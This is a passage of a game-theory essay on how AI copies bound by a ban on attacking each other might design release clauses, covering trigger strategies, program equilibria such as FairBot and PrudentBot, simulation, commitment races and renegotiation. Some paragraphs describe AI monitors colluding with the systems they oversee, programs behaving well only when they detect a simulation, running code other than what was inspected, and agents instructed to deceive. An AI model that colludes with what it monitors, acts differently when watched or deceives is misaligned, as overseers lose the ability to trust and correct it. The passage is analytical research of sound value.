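The clause also has a use that doesn't depend on deterrence. Suppose A could attack but prefers not to. It gets 3 by keeping the peace, 2 by attacking a helpless victim and 1 by attacking a victim that fights back. B gets 3 if A keeps the peace. If A attacks, B gets 1 with a release clause and 0 without one. B chooses beforehand whether to include the clause.

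A keeps the peace whether or not B includes the clause, so B gets 3 either way. Either choice fits a Nash equilibrium that is also subgame perfect, because A acts sensibly after both. If B includes the clause, that looks like a matter of taste.

Suppose A attacks by mistake with a small probability ε. On average, B gets 3(1 − ε) + ε with the clause and 3(1 − ε) without it. The clause is better by ε, so the two versions tie only if ε is exactly 0, which is the case Astazha's argument assumes.

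In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, the game theorist Reinhard Selten (1975) proposed a test that separates them. He had earlier introduced subgame perfection, but found that it left some problems with unreached parts of a game unsolved. In the new test, now called trembling-hand perfection, every player has at least a small probability of taking each available act, as if their hand might slip. An equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria in games with such slips as the minimum probabilities shrink towards zero. The equilibrium in which B leaves out the clause fails, because leaving it out is never B's best choice in a game with slips.

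In Selten's test, the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero, but a real ban's failure rate may not. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), which models strikes among many agents, instead gives the agents errors of a fixed size. That is closer to the copies' situation, since a device that fails once in a thousand years keeps failing at that rate.

Some years before Selten's paper, Schelling included a fixed chance of error in a model of surprise attack, in an essay first published as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). Two players each get 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets h and the victim loses h, where h is less than 1. Neither wants to attack, but a player who decides not to may attack anyway, through error or irrationality. If h is 0.5, both hold back as long as each player's chance of attacking anyway is below one half. If either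 chance goes above one half, both attack deliberately. The fear of attack therefore changes their decisions abruptly at that threshold rather than gradually.

The peace survives error rates of up to 1 − h, where h is both the attacker's gain from a surprise attack and the victim's loss. If h were only 0.2, the limit would be 80%. A release clause should similarly make the copies' peace more tolerant of mistakes, because it reduces what an attacker can expect to gain.

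### Trigger strategies

In a repeated game, where the same players meet over multiple rounds, players can keep the peace without a ban by following a trigger strategy. They cooperate until some event occurs, then switch to a punishment. In the strictest version, the grim trigger, a player keeps the peace until the other attacks and then attacks in every later round.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let δ be the chance that there will be another round. A copy that keeps the peace gets 3 per round. A copy that attacks gets 5 once and then 1 per round. Peace is at least as good if

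3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least one half. The punishment is credible because once both copies expect to attack in every round, neither can do better by stopping.

The grim trigger and the release clause have the same conditional form, and in both cases the threat of punishment can keep the peace without being carried out. But in an ordinary repeated game, the victim can always respond in the next round. Suppose instead that after an attack the victim can respond with probability r and is otherwise helpless for good, which gives the attacker 5 in every later round. Peace then requires r × δ ≥ 1/2. If there is an 80% chance of another round, the victim needs at least a 62.5% chance of being able to respond. If r is below one half, no value of δ is high enough, so patience can't make up for the victim's inability to respond.

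Both copies could adopt the rule "attack if and only if the other attacks". Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study games in which players submit conditional choices like this one. They prove that in a two-player game such choices can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone, including mutual peace in the prisoner's dilemma. But two identical rules of this form fit mutual attack as well as mutual peace. Bastianello and Ismail settle such cases by selecting an outcome that is at least as good for everyone as the alternatives. The word "first" in "unless the other attacks first" does the same job for the copies, since neither can be released until somebody breaks the ban. (Conditions that refer to the other agent's source code raise problems of their own.)

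### What should set off the clause?

Whoever writes a release clause must choose its trigger. A clause triggered only by a successful attack may release the victim too late. Releasing the victim when the rival attempts an attack, as Voldemort's curse does, gives a higher r, because some attempts fail and others take time. Releasing the victim when the rival starts to prepare raises r further.

But the copies can't easily tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. If preparation triggers the release clause, two frightened copies can release each other from the commitment even though neither wanted a fight. An earlier trigger also creates more opportunities for baiting and false alarms.

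Schelling recommends tying a threat to visible acts rather than intentions, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary. Carrying a weapon may be easier to penalise than using one, because everyone can see someone carrying it. He also warns that a vague limit weakens a threat, since both sides may prefer to decide, when the time comes, that it hasn't been crossed. For the copies, this favours making the trigger an attempt, or a short list of specific and visible preparations, over a general phrase such as "hostile conduct".

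### Whom should it release?

In a group, the clause could release only the victim of an attack or every copy except the attacker. Suppose there are five copies, each with a 10% chance of being able to respond to an attack. If the clause releases only the victim, the attacker faces a 10% chance of a response and expects to gain 8.2. If it releases all four other copies, the chance of a response rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and the attacker's expected gain falls to about 3.8. With a one-in-five chance of finding a loophole, a search is then worth about 0.76, which is less than what the searcher gives up to search if nobody else is searching.

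*MAD with Aliens?* (2013) applies a similar calculation to civilisations on different planets. An attacker has to escape retaliation by its victim and intervention by any third civilisation, so the chance of a response is one minus the chance of escaping them all. The paper adds that nobody knows what chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. The search model has exact thresholds only because its payoffs are invented.

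Collective release matters more in a larger group, where a lone finder has more to win. In the earlier example of twenty copies, a 5% chance of gaining 190 made a search worth 9.5. Suppose any attack releases all nineteen others, each can answer with probability 0.1, and the attacker loses the whole prize and a further 8 if even one answers. The chance that somebody answers is then 86%, and a search is worth only about 0.94 if nobody else is searching. The attacker can't avoid this by attacking the others one at a time, because the first attack releases them all.

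These figures assume that the others fail independently, which is doubtful for copies. If a trick that disables one disables them all, the chance that somebody answers in the group of five falls from 34% to 10%. Copies need to prepare in different ways to benefit from being in a larger group.

The benefit also shrinks if the group has to act together. If at least two of the four must be able to answer, the chance falls from 34% to about 5%. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) examines the related question of which voting rules give a coalition the best deterrence. If a coalition can act only after a vote, an attacker needs to consider the voting rule as well as the weapons.

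When one copy attacks, collective release should free the others to attack only that copy. If one attack freed every copy to attack every other, a peaceful copy would lose its protection because of what another copy did, and it might then attack a bystander out of fear. Schelling argues in his discussion of deterrence that a threat of destruction works only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy those who comply.

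### How long should it last, and how far can the response go?

Like the grim trigger, a permanent release gives the strongest deterrent, but one mistake ends the peace for good. A permanent release also leaves an attacker with no reason to stop. Schelling thinks an opponent will fight like a trapped lion unless he has some tolerable way out.

A temporary release lets peace resume after an attack, but it deters less than a permanent one. In the repeated game, if the victim can always answer and an attack leads to two rounds of fighting before peace resumes, the attacker gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. Deterrence then requires δ + δ² to be at least 1, so δ must be at least about 62%, compared with 50% for permanent release. A single round of fighting would never be quite enough. A clause that lapses as soon as the threat ends may therefore be too lenient, because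 the attacker can stop when it has what it wants.

Limiting the response raises the same trade-off. If the clause lets a victim defeat an attack but not punish it, the attacker loses nothing by failing and still gains 10 by succeeding. Someone who has yet to search for a loophole is then deterred only if r is at least 0.5, rather than 0.28. A copy that already holds a loophole will attack unless r is 1.

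In practice r depends on how the attacker chooses to attack, which weakens this apparent case for having no limit. Schelling observes that if any transgression brings all-out retaliation, someone who decides to transgress has every reason to begin with an all-out strike. A copy that might have settled for stealing a rival's weapon would try to destroy the rival instead, which lowers r. Where attacks vary in size, a proportionate response avoids this incentive. Schelling prefers to break a large threat into a series of small ones where possible, as when a donor cuts foreign aid slightly for each small misuse of funds. Carrying out the first few threats makes the rest believable.

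With the payoffs used here, I would start with a clause that frees every copy from its commitment toward an attacker as soon as the attacker makes a first attempt. The release would last for a fixed period longer than the attack and allow a proportionate response. Someone writing the clause who feared mistakes more than loopholes would release fewer copies or shorten the period.

### When nobody can answer

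If the first strike leaves nobody able to respond, r is 0 and the model gives the same results as without the clause. An attacker who knows this will ignore the clause, whatever it permits. *First Attack, Final Offensive* describes an agent as ended when it can no longer make decisions or its decisions no longer matter, and no wording can release such an agent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, as a case like this. In its model, the first side to build such a system that obeys it dominates the other side completely, so fear of retaliation, which deters a nuclear attack, gives the leader no reason to wait. That conclusion depends on the assumption of complete dominance. If the loser kept some ability to respond, the model would behave more like the copies' clause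 at a low r.

A release clause needs physical support. Schelling argues that a balance between two armed sides is stable only if neither can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. 200 bombers that are safe from attack may therefore be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. He also calculates how many missiles an attacker would need to reduce its victim to 100, if each of the attacker's missiles has an even chance of destroying one of the victim's. The attacker needs a little over 200 missiles against 200, over 800 against 400, and over 2,400 against 800. Larger forces on both sides can therefore make a first strike harder.

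Copies have particular difficulty protecting what they would need in order to respond. If A hides a weapon in the place that seems cleverest, that place will seem cleverest to its copy B too, so A should choose the place by coin toss.

A copy can also gain by protecting its rival. Schelling gives the example of two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy one for them, because they can't do business otherwise. In the search model at r = 0.3, both copies may be searching out of fear and getting −3.21 each. If each helped the other to raise r to 0.33, neither would have a reason to search. A would give up a chance to attack, but B's fear had already made attacking less worthwhile for A.

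### Permission to retaliate and commitment to retaliate

In the model so far, a victim responds whenever it can. But a release clause only permits a response, and the victim then decides whether one is worthwhile. If w is the probability that a victim able to respond chooses to, an attacker faces a response with probability r × w, and the thresholds apply to that product. If a victim could respond 80% of the time but would choose to in only a third of those cases, the product is about 0.27, which is just too low to deter a search.

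With the search model's payoffs, a victim is willing to fight, because it loses 8 by fighting and 20 by giving way. Schelling would call its threat to fight just a report of its incentives, and an attacker has no reason to doubt it.

This changes if fighting becomes more destructive. Suppose D, the loss to each side in a fight, rises from 8 to 19. An attacker then has more to lose, so an r of about 0.17 is enough to deter a copy from searching when the other doesn't. But if D rises to 21, a victim would rather give way and lose 20 than fight and lose 21. The attacker can work this out and expects no response, even though the clause still permits one, so deterrence disappears. Baliga and Sjöström get a related result in their territorial model, where a greater loss from conflict can make conflict more likely because each side expects the other to concede more to avoid it.

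A commitment to retaliate would close this gap by removing the victim's option to give way. Schelling notes that a person who threatens an act they wouldn't want to carry out needs a way to change their own incentives. They can stake their reputation on the threat, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. They could also pretend, for instance by acting vengeful, but this is unlikely to work between copies, because an attacker that would give way in the victim's position has good reason to think that the victim will too.

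Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, uses nuisance lawsuits to show that paying costs early can make a threat credible. This could help a victim with the ruinous payoffs used earlier, which gets −1 by striking back and 0 by giving way. Suppose the victim can make a nonrefundable advance payment of 1.5 towards the cost of striking back. After an attack, it now gets −1.5 by giving way and still gets −1 by striking back, so it strikes back. If the attacker can see the payment and stays peaceful, the victim gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, instead of the 0 it would get by giving way without having paid. Rasmusen also mentions rewards other than money, and a real desire for revenge would have the same effect without the advance payment.

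The ban could make retaliation compulsory by replacing "the victim may respond" with "the victim must respond". This would give an attacker more to fear, but the copies would be worse off whenever deterrence failed. Schelling observes that once someone has ignored a threat, it no longer serves its purpose and both sides would like a way to avoid carrying it out. A victim who is only permitted to retaliate can hold back, but a compulsory rule forces the victim to fight even if the attack was a mistake and the fight will ruin both copies.

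## Release conditions that read the other agent's program

A release clause triggered by an attack does not help a victim that the first strike has disabled. Programs can do better if they can read each other before they act. A copy can then keep the peace only if the other copy is going to keep it. If the other's code shows that it will attack, both attack at the same time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the attacker then gets 1 instead of 5, even if r, the chance that a victim can respond after an attack, is zero.

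### From conditional actions to conditional programs

The game theorist Nigel Howard studied conditional commitments in the prisoner's dilemma in a 1971 book. In his metagames, as Bastianello and Ismail describe them, player A chooses a rule for responding to player B's action, and B chooses an action. If A's rule is to do whatever B does, B gets 3 by keeping the peace and 1 by attacking, so B keeps the peace. But this isn't an equilibrium, because A could switch to a rule of always attacking and get 5.

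Peace becomes stable if B can respond to A's rule, not just A's action. Suppose B keeps the peace if A's rule is to match, and attacks if A has any other rule. A gets 3 by matching and at most 1 otherwise. B also gets 3, and can't do better against a player that matches.

In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee wrote a condition of this kind as a computer program that cooperates if the other player's code is the same as its own and otherwise defects. In this field, "cooperate" means keep the peace and "defect" means attack. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the general idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium, which means a pair of programs that can read each other, where neither program's author gains by submitting a different one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls McAfee's program CliqueBot because it cooperates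 only with a clique of programs identical to itself.

A pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium for the following reasons:

1. If both authors submit CliqueBot, the two texts match, both programs keep the peace and each author gets 3.
2. If A's author submits anything else, the texts differ and B's CliqueBot attacks.
3. A's new program then gets 1 if it attacks and 0 if it keeps the peace, and both are less than 3.
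4. So A's author has no reason to switch, and neither does B's.

As in the original game, two programs that always attack are an equilibrium, so letting programs read each other makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A pair that always keeps the peace is still not an equilibrium, because either author would gain by switching to a program that attacks.

CliqueBot stops anyone from exploiting a peaceful program, but it breaks easily. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a tiny, irrelevant change to a program's code, such as a new comment, which the computer ignores, is enough to make a CliqueBot attack it. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages would also attack each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but somebody would have to write it in advance.

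Copies start with identical code, but CliqueBot's author would have to decide whether to compare their memories as well. If the comparison includes memories, the copies stop matching as soon as they have different experiences. If it covers only code, a copy could pass the test while its memory contains a plan of attack that the shared code will carry out.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

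Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which is the game theorist's term for a result about the whole range of outcomes that equilibria can support. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state it as follows. Programs can support a set of average payoffs in equilibrium if and only if:

- the players can produce those payoffs with strategies they carry out independently, including random ones; and
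- each player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

In the copies' game, the minimax payoff is 1, because a copy whose rival attacks can attack back. Mutual peace gives each copy 3, so programs can support it. But they can also support B always keeping the peace while A attacks two times out of three. A then averages about 4.33 and B averages exactly 1. B has no reason to change its program if A's program would respond to any change by always attacking.

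In 2010 Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a folk theorem for conditional commitment devices, which need not be computer programs. Two conditions can refer to each other in a circle, or fit several outcomes at once, and the devices in their paper avoid both problems. Neither folk theorem provides a reason to expect the equal peace rather than the arrangement that favours A.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

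Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would recognise a cooperative opponent however its code was written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that will defect against it.

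Two FairBots make peace when they meet, though this is not obvious. Each needs a proof about the other, and mutual peace and mutual attack both look consistent. The natural guess is that each proof depends on the other, so both searches run out and both FairBots attack. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question got it wrong at first.

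In fact they both cooperate. The proof, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The argument runs:

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose P is provable. Then each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate.
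3. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
4. Step 3 follows from the two programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the proof system can prove P.
6. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

This argument also works when the two programs have different text. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, as do some that use different proof systems, so adding a comment to one program no longer leads to mutual defection.

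Reversing the condition changes whether two copies keep the peace. FairBot attacks unless it can prove that the other will keep the peace. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies the reverse, CupodBot, which keeps the peace unless it can prove that the other will attack. Two CupodBots attack each other, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than FairBot and is the closest equivalent of "no copy may attack unless the other attacks". Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the argument above gives each CupodBot a proof that the other will attack.

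Duclaux and colleagues also prove that when CupodBot meets a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, FairBot attacks and CupodBot keeps the peace. So if copies with the same code will read one another, their author should make peace depend on proof of peace rather than make release depend on proof of attack.

### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot keeps the peace with a program that always keeps the peace, which gives it 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, and they correct it with a program they call PrudentBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both of the following:

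- the other program will cooperate with PrudentBot; and
- the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no program can exploit it. It defects against a program that always cooperates, because it cooperates only with programs that defect against a defector.

Proving that requirement takes stronger axioms. To show that FairBot would attack a program that always attacks, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails. An inconsistent proof system can prove anything, so the search is certain to fail only if the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a second system that adds the consistency of the first as an axiom.

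A copy that obeys an unconditional ban on attack is an unconditional cooperator, so PrudentBot attacks it. If the same copy were programmed to fight an attacker, PrudentBot would leave it alone. A release clause that others can read therefore protects a copy before anyone has attacked, which adds to the case for the clause. But PrudentBot is a dangerous choice for an author who wants to protect every copy because, unlike FairBot, it attacks the copies that would never have attacked anyone.

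### Reasoners with limited time

The FairBot and PrudentBot of Barasz and colleagues can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch considers a FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small for any proof to fit, two such FairBots attack each other. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the two FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. Two differently written programs with different limits also cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

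PrudentBot's check is harder to carry out when proof length is limited. Duclaux and colleagues explain that a proof that another program's search has failed may be longer than that search allowed. Whether a program can always fit such a proof within the same limit depends on an unsolved problem in mathematical logic. This open question applies to copies because they begin with equal limits.

Proofs about programs also take a lot of work. Duclaux and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to prove how the short programs in a small library treat one another, and the result runs to about 159,000 lines. Automation helps, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. But Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, even with unlimited time.

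### Simulation instead of proof

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But if A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on, neither ever reaches a decision. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution, which Cooper and colleagues build on. With a small probability e, the program cooperates without simulating the other. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

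When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the move of the one it simulated, so both original programs cooperate. A program's decision takes 1/e runs on average, counting its own, or ten runs if e is 0.1.

Now suppose that B always attacks. The simulating program keeps the peace with probability e and attacks otherwise, so B gets:

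5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e

B would get 3 by keeping the peace, so it gains nothing by attacking as long as 1 + 4e ≤ 3, or e ≤ 1/2.

This limit is too high if B can act at random. Suppose B attacks with probability x and makes a fresh random choice each time its program runs. The simulation may then show a peaceful B when the real one is about to attack. B's average payoff is (1 − (1 − e)x)(3 + x) + x. If e is 1/2 and B attacks half the time, B averages 3.125, slightly more than it would get from peace. To ensure that B can't gain from any such mixture, e must be at most 1/3.

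Simulation works on programs that nobody can interpret, and it treats two programs alike if they behave alike. But a program that can tell whether it is in a simulation could stay peaceful there, then attack in the real game and get a payoff of 5.

Simulation is also harder in groups of three or more. If a program simulates each of two others with probability 1 − e, every run leads to an average of 2 − 2e more. This is more than one when e is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply forever. The program could simulate one randomly chosen opponent instead, but then it may not be able to determine whom to punish. If A sees B attack in a simulation, B may have attacked first, or B may be punishing C for an attack that A didn't see.

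Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives a shortened version of the sequence, so it runs fewer layers and the process always ends. A program can then simulate every player and respond to a whole history of moves, as if the players had met repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues prove that with shared random numbers, these programs can support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, they still support more outcomes than Oesterheld's original program, but no program that relies on simulation can support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. An agent could give its copies a shared sequence before they separate, which is one more reason to make such arrangements early.

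### When programs can see only part of each other

So far each program has had complete and accurate access to the other. Duclaux and colleagues instead give each program only a set of probabilities for which program it faces. A program cooperates if the other is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with, and they call the required probability its caution level. They measure transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removes.

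They then had eight short programs play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They calculated the equilibria at each level of transparency, and simulated populations in which programs with higher scores became more common.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual attack when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully peaceful equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, peace required a transparency of only 0.14 if programs received information about each other's behaviour, and 0.07 if they received information about each other's code. When programs required certainty, peace required complete transparency. These numbers depend on which eight programs take part, so the existence of a threshold is more informative than its exact value.

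Duclaux and colleagues have AI oversight in mind, where one system is supposed to report another's misconduct and mutual cooperation amounts to collusion. A designer of such oversight would want to keep transparency below the threshold, while someone writing a ban on attack wants to keep it above.

They also prove a limit on this approach. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Then, if neither player picks a program at random, the programs can support only the equilibria of the original game, which here means mutual attack. Reading a rival's code therefore doesn't protect a copy if the rival can run something else, so the copy needs evidence that the rival will run the code it read.

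Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a version in which players choose numbers instead of writing code. A chooses θ_A and cooperates with probability σ(θ_A + γθ_B), while B chooses θ_B and cooperates with probability σ(θ_B + γθ_A). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the coupling γ measures how strongly each player's conduct responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

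Suppose both players start out equally likely to cooperate or defect, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A small increase in A's chance of cooperating lowers A's expected payoff by 1.5 per unit, while the same increase in B's chance raises it by 3.5. A's adjustment changes B's chance by γ times as much as A's own, so selfish players move towards cooperation if 3.5γ is more than 1.5. The threshold for γ is therefore 3/7, or about 0.43, and below it they move towards defection.

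The basic model fixes γ, so neither player can decide to stop responding to the other. Todorov and colleagues also let neural networks learn how strongly to respond while the players were learning what to do. The networks reached cooperation if they began above the threshold, but did not reliably reach it if they began with no response. Selfish learning can therefore maintain conditional cooperation that someone has already set up, but may not find it from scratch.

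### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Early attempts to play these games with ordinary code went badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read their opponents' code. The top three programs ignored that code and played at random.

Language models may be better at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just relying on helpful labels. Models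 were less accurate on strategies that used randomness.

Suppose a reader keeps the peace with programs it judges peaceful and attacks the rest, and its judgement is right with probability a. Against this reader, a peaceful program averages 3a and an attacking program averages 5(1 − a) + a, or 5 − 4a. Peace is better if a is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 84%, the accuracy in this test, a peaceful program averages 2.52 and an attacking one 1.64. An evidential decision theorist needs the same 71% chance that two copies will choose alike in order to choose peace. Here a causal decision theorist has reason to choose peace too, because the choice of program causes the reader's response. But the strategies in this test came from a public library, and the people who wrote them weren't trying to mislead a reader.

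Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of a single model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each match, the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The agents told to play honestly cooperated, but relied heavily on countermeasures to defend themselves.

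*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the response. A language model reads an opponent's code, writes a program to play against it, and improves that program using its scores and the results of software tests. Lin, Zhu and colleagues report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. Players in such games mostly want the same thing, so the results are weaker evidence about how the method would perform against rivals who would gain by attacking.

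In Glass, players submit strategies in plain English instead of code, and a language model decides what each strategy implies when it meets another. One player has a sum of 60 and, after reading the other's strategy, either shares it equally or keeps it all. The players then swap roles. Each extra unit of money is worth less than the last, so when the sum is shared, the giver loses about 0.68 in value and the recipient gains about 3.43, roughly five times as much.

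In a tournament of nine strategies, the seven conditional ones finished in the top seven places. The winner, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it. By Glass's scoring formula, Mirror got about 59 points, the strategy that always shares got 48 and the one that always takes got 40. Three of the seven conditional strategies took from the unconditional sharer. One of them did so to penalize sharing with takers, which makes taking more profitable.

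Another strategy, Chivalry, protects unconditional sharers by treating each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. A player that takes from an unconditional sharer gains 0.68 but loses 3.43 when it meets a player using Chivalry. Exploitation therefore yields a net gain only if there are more than about five unconditional sharers for each player using Chivalry. A few copies with such a clause could protect others still under an unconditional rule, much as collective release protects a victim that can't respond.

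Glass's nine strategies are a small sample, and he both chose the entrants and wrote the tournament's rules. A language model can also misread a strategy. If it fails even once to recognise a peaceful player's good intentions, that player loses as much as it would by sharing with five others.

### Commitment races

Conditions can also conflict. In Bastianello and Ismail's example, one person will go on holiday only if the other goes, while the other will go only if the first stays at home. No outcome satisfies both conditions, and in their basic model the players then get the worst payoff in the game.

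Programs can clash even when they always produce an outcome. Suppose two copies have ruled out attacking each other and must divide something valuable. Each can accept an equal share or demand a larger one.

| | B accepts an equal share | B demands the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts an equal share** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A demands the larger share** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a copy that knows the other will demand the larger share does better to give way, since it then gets 1 instead of 0. If A visibly commits to the demand before B acts, B gives way and A gets 5. B could have done the same to A, so each copy wants to commit first.

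The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem the commitment race in a 2019 essay. An agent that takes time to work out which commitments would be wise may find that its rival has already made one. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit early, when they know least. If two agents commit before either can see what the other has done, they end up in conflict.

Suppose each copy can commit early or wait, and let q be the chance that the other copy commits early. A copy that waits gives way if the other has committed, and shares equally if the other has also waited.

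- **Committing early** is worth 5(1 − q) + 0q = 5 − 5q.
- **Waiting** is worth 3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q.

Committing is better if q is below two thirds. In the equilibrium where both copies behave alike, each commits with probability 2/3. They clash 4/9 of the time, or about 44%, and average 1.67 each, when both could have had 3 by waiting. (Copies that know they will choose alike, and treat that as a reason, would compare 0 with 3 and wait.)

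Reading each other's programs doesn't prevent this, because the people who write the programs have to choose them before seeing what they will face. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates the problem with two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

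A stubborn assistant always insists on its person's favourite slot. A flexible one asks for its person's favourite too, but gives way if it reads that the other is stubborn. If f is the chance that the other assistant is flexible, a stubborn assistant gets 3f on average and a flexible one gets 1 − f, because two flexible assistants each hold out for their own slot and get nothing. Stubbornness is therefore better whenever f is above one in four. If both people think the other's assistant is probably flexible, both send a stubborn one and the meeting never happens.

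### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the players' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, however the original instructions would have turned out, and sometimes leaves somebody better off. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither country lowers its chance of getting the territory, and both avoid the fighting.

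DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default program, which could be as stubborn as its author likes, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. It then works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, play the default.
2. Work out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
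3. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same better one, play your part in the better outcome.
4. Otherwise, play the default.

If two stubborn assistants had rules that replaced a clash with slot 3, each person would get 1 instead of 0. The assistants would still be as stubborn as before against an assistant that doesn't renegotiate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give two conditions under which each player will always prefer some program that renegotiates, even though an author might worry that willingness to renegotiate looks like weakness. Players must be sure that, when no renegotiation takes place, nobody will treat a renegotiating program worse than its default, and they must choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. Under similar assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient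 outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. In the meeting example and in the game of chicken, this guarantees each player a payoff of at least 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can have beliefs that leave them with no more than this minimum.

The programs must also be able to read each other's code exactly and confirm that it follows the renegotiating pattern. This brings back part of CliqueBot's weakness, because a program that would renegotiate may still fail the check if its structure is unfamiliar.

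Renegotiation can also encourage copies to risk clashes by making them less harmful. It is a safe improvement on a given pair of defaults, but authors may choose more aggressive defaults once they know that a clash will be softened. In the game of chicken, suppose that renegotiation raises the value of a clash from 0 to 1 for each copy. Committing early is now worth 5 − 4q and waiting is still worth 3 − 2q, so committing is better unless the other copy is certain to commit. If both commit, each gets 1, less than the average of 1.67 without renegotiation.

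If a clash led to equal shares instead, both copies would still commit but each would get 3. Renegotiation improves on the earlier average whenever each copy gets more than 1.67 from a clash. Copies are well placed to agree on equal shares if their original writes the renegotiation rule before copying itself.

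## How a release clause can be exploited

Under a ban with a release clause, a copy that wants to attack can search for a loophole, or it can provoke the other copy into attacking first. The other copy's attack triggers the clause and releases the first copy from the ban. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* contains two examples of such provocation.

### The baited shot

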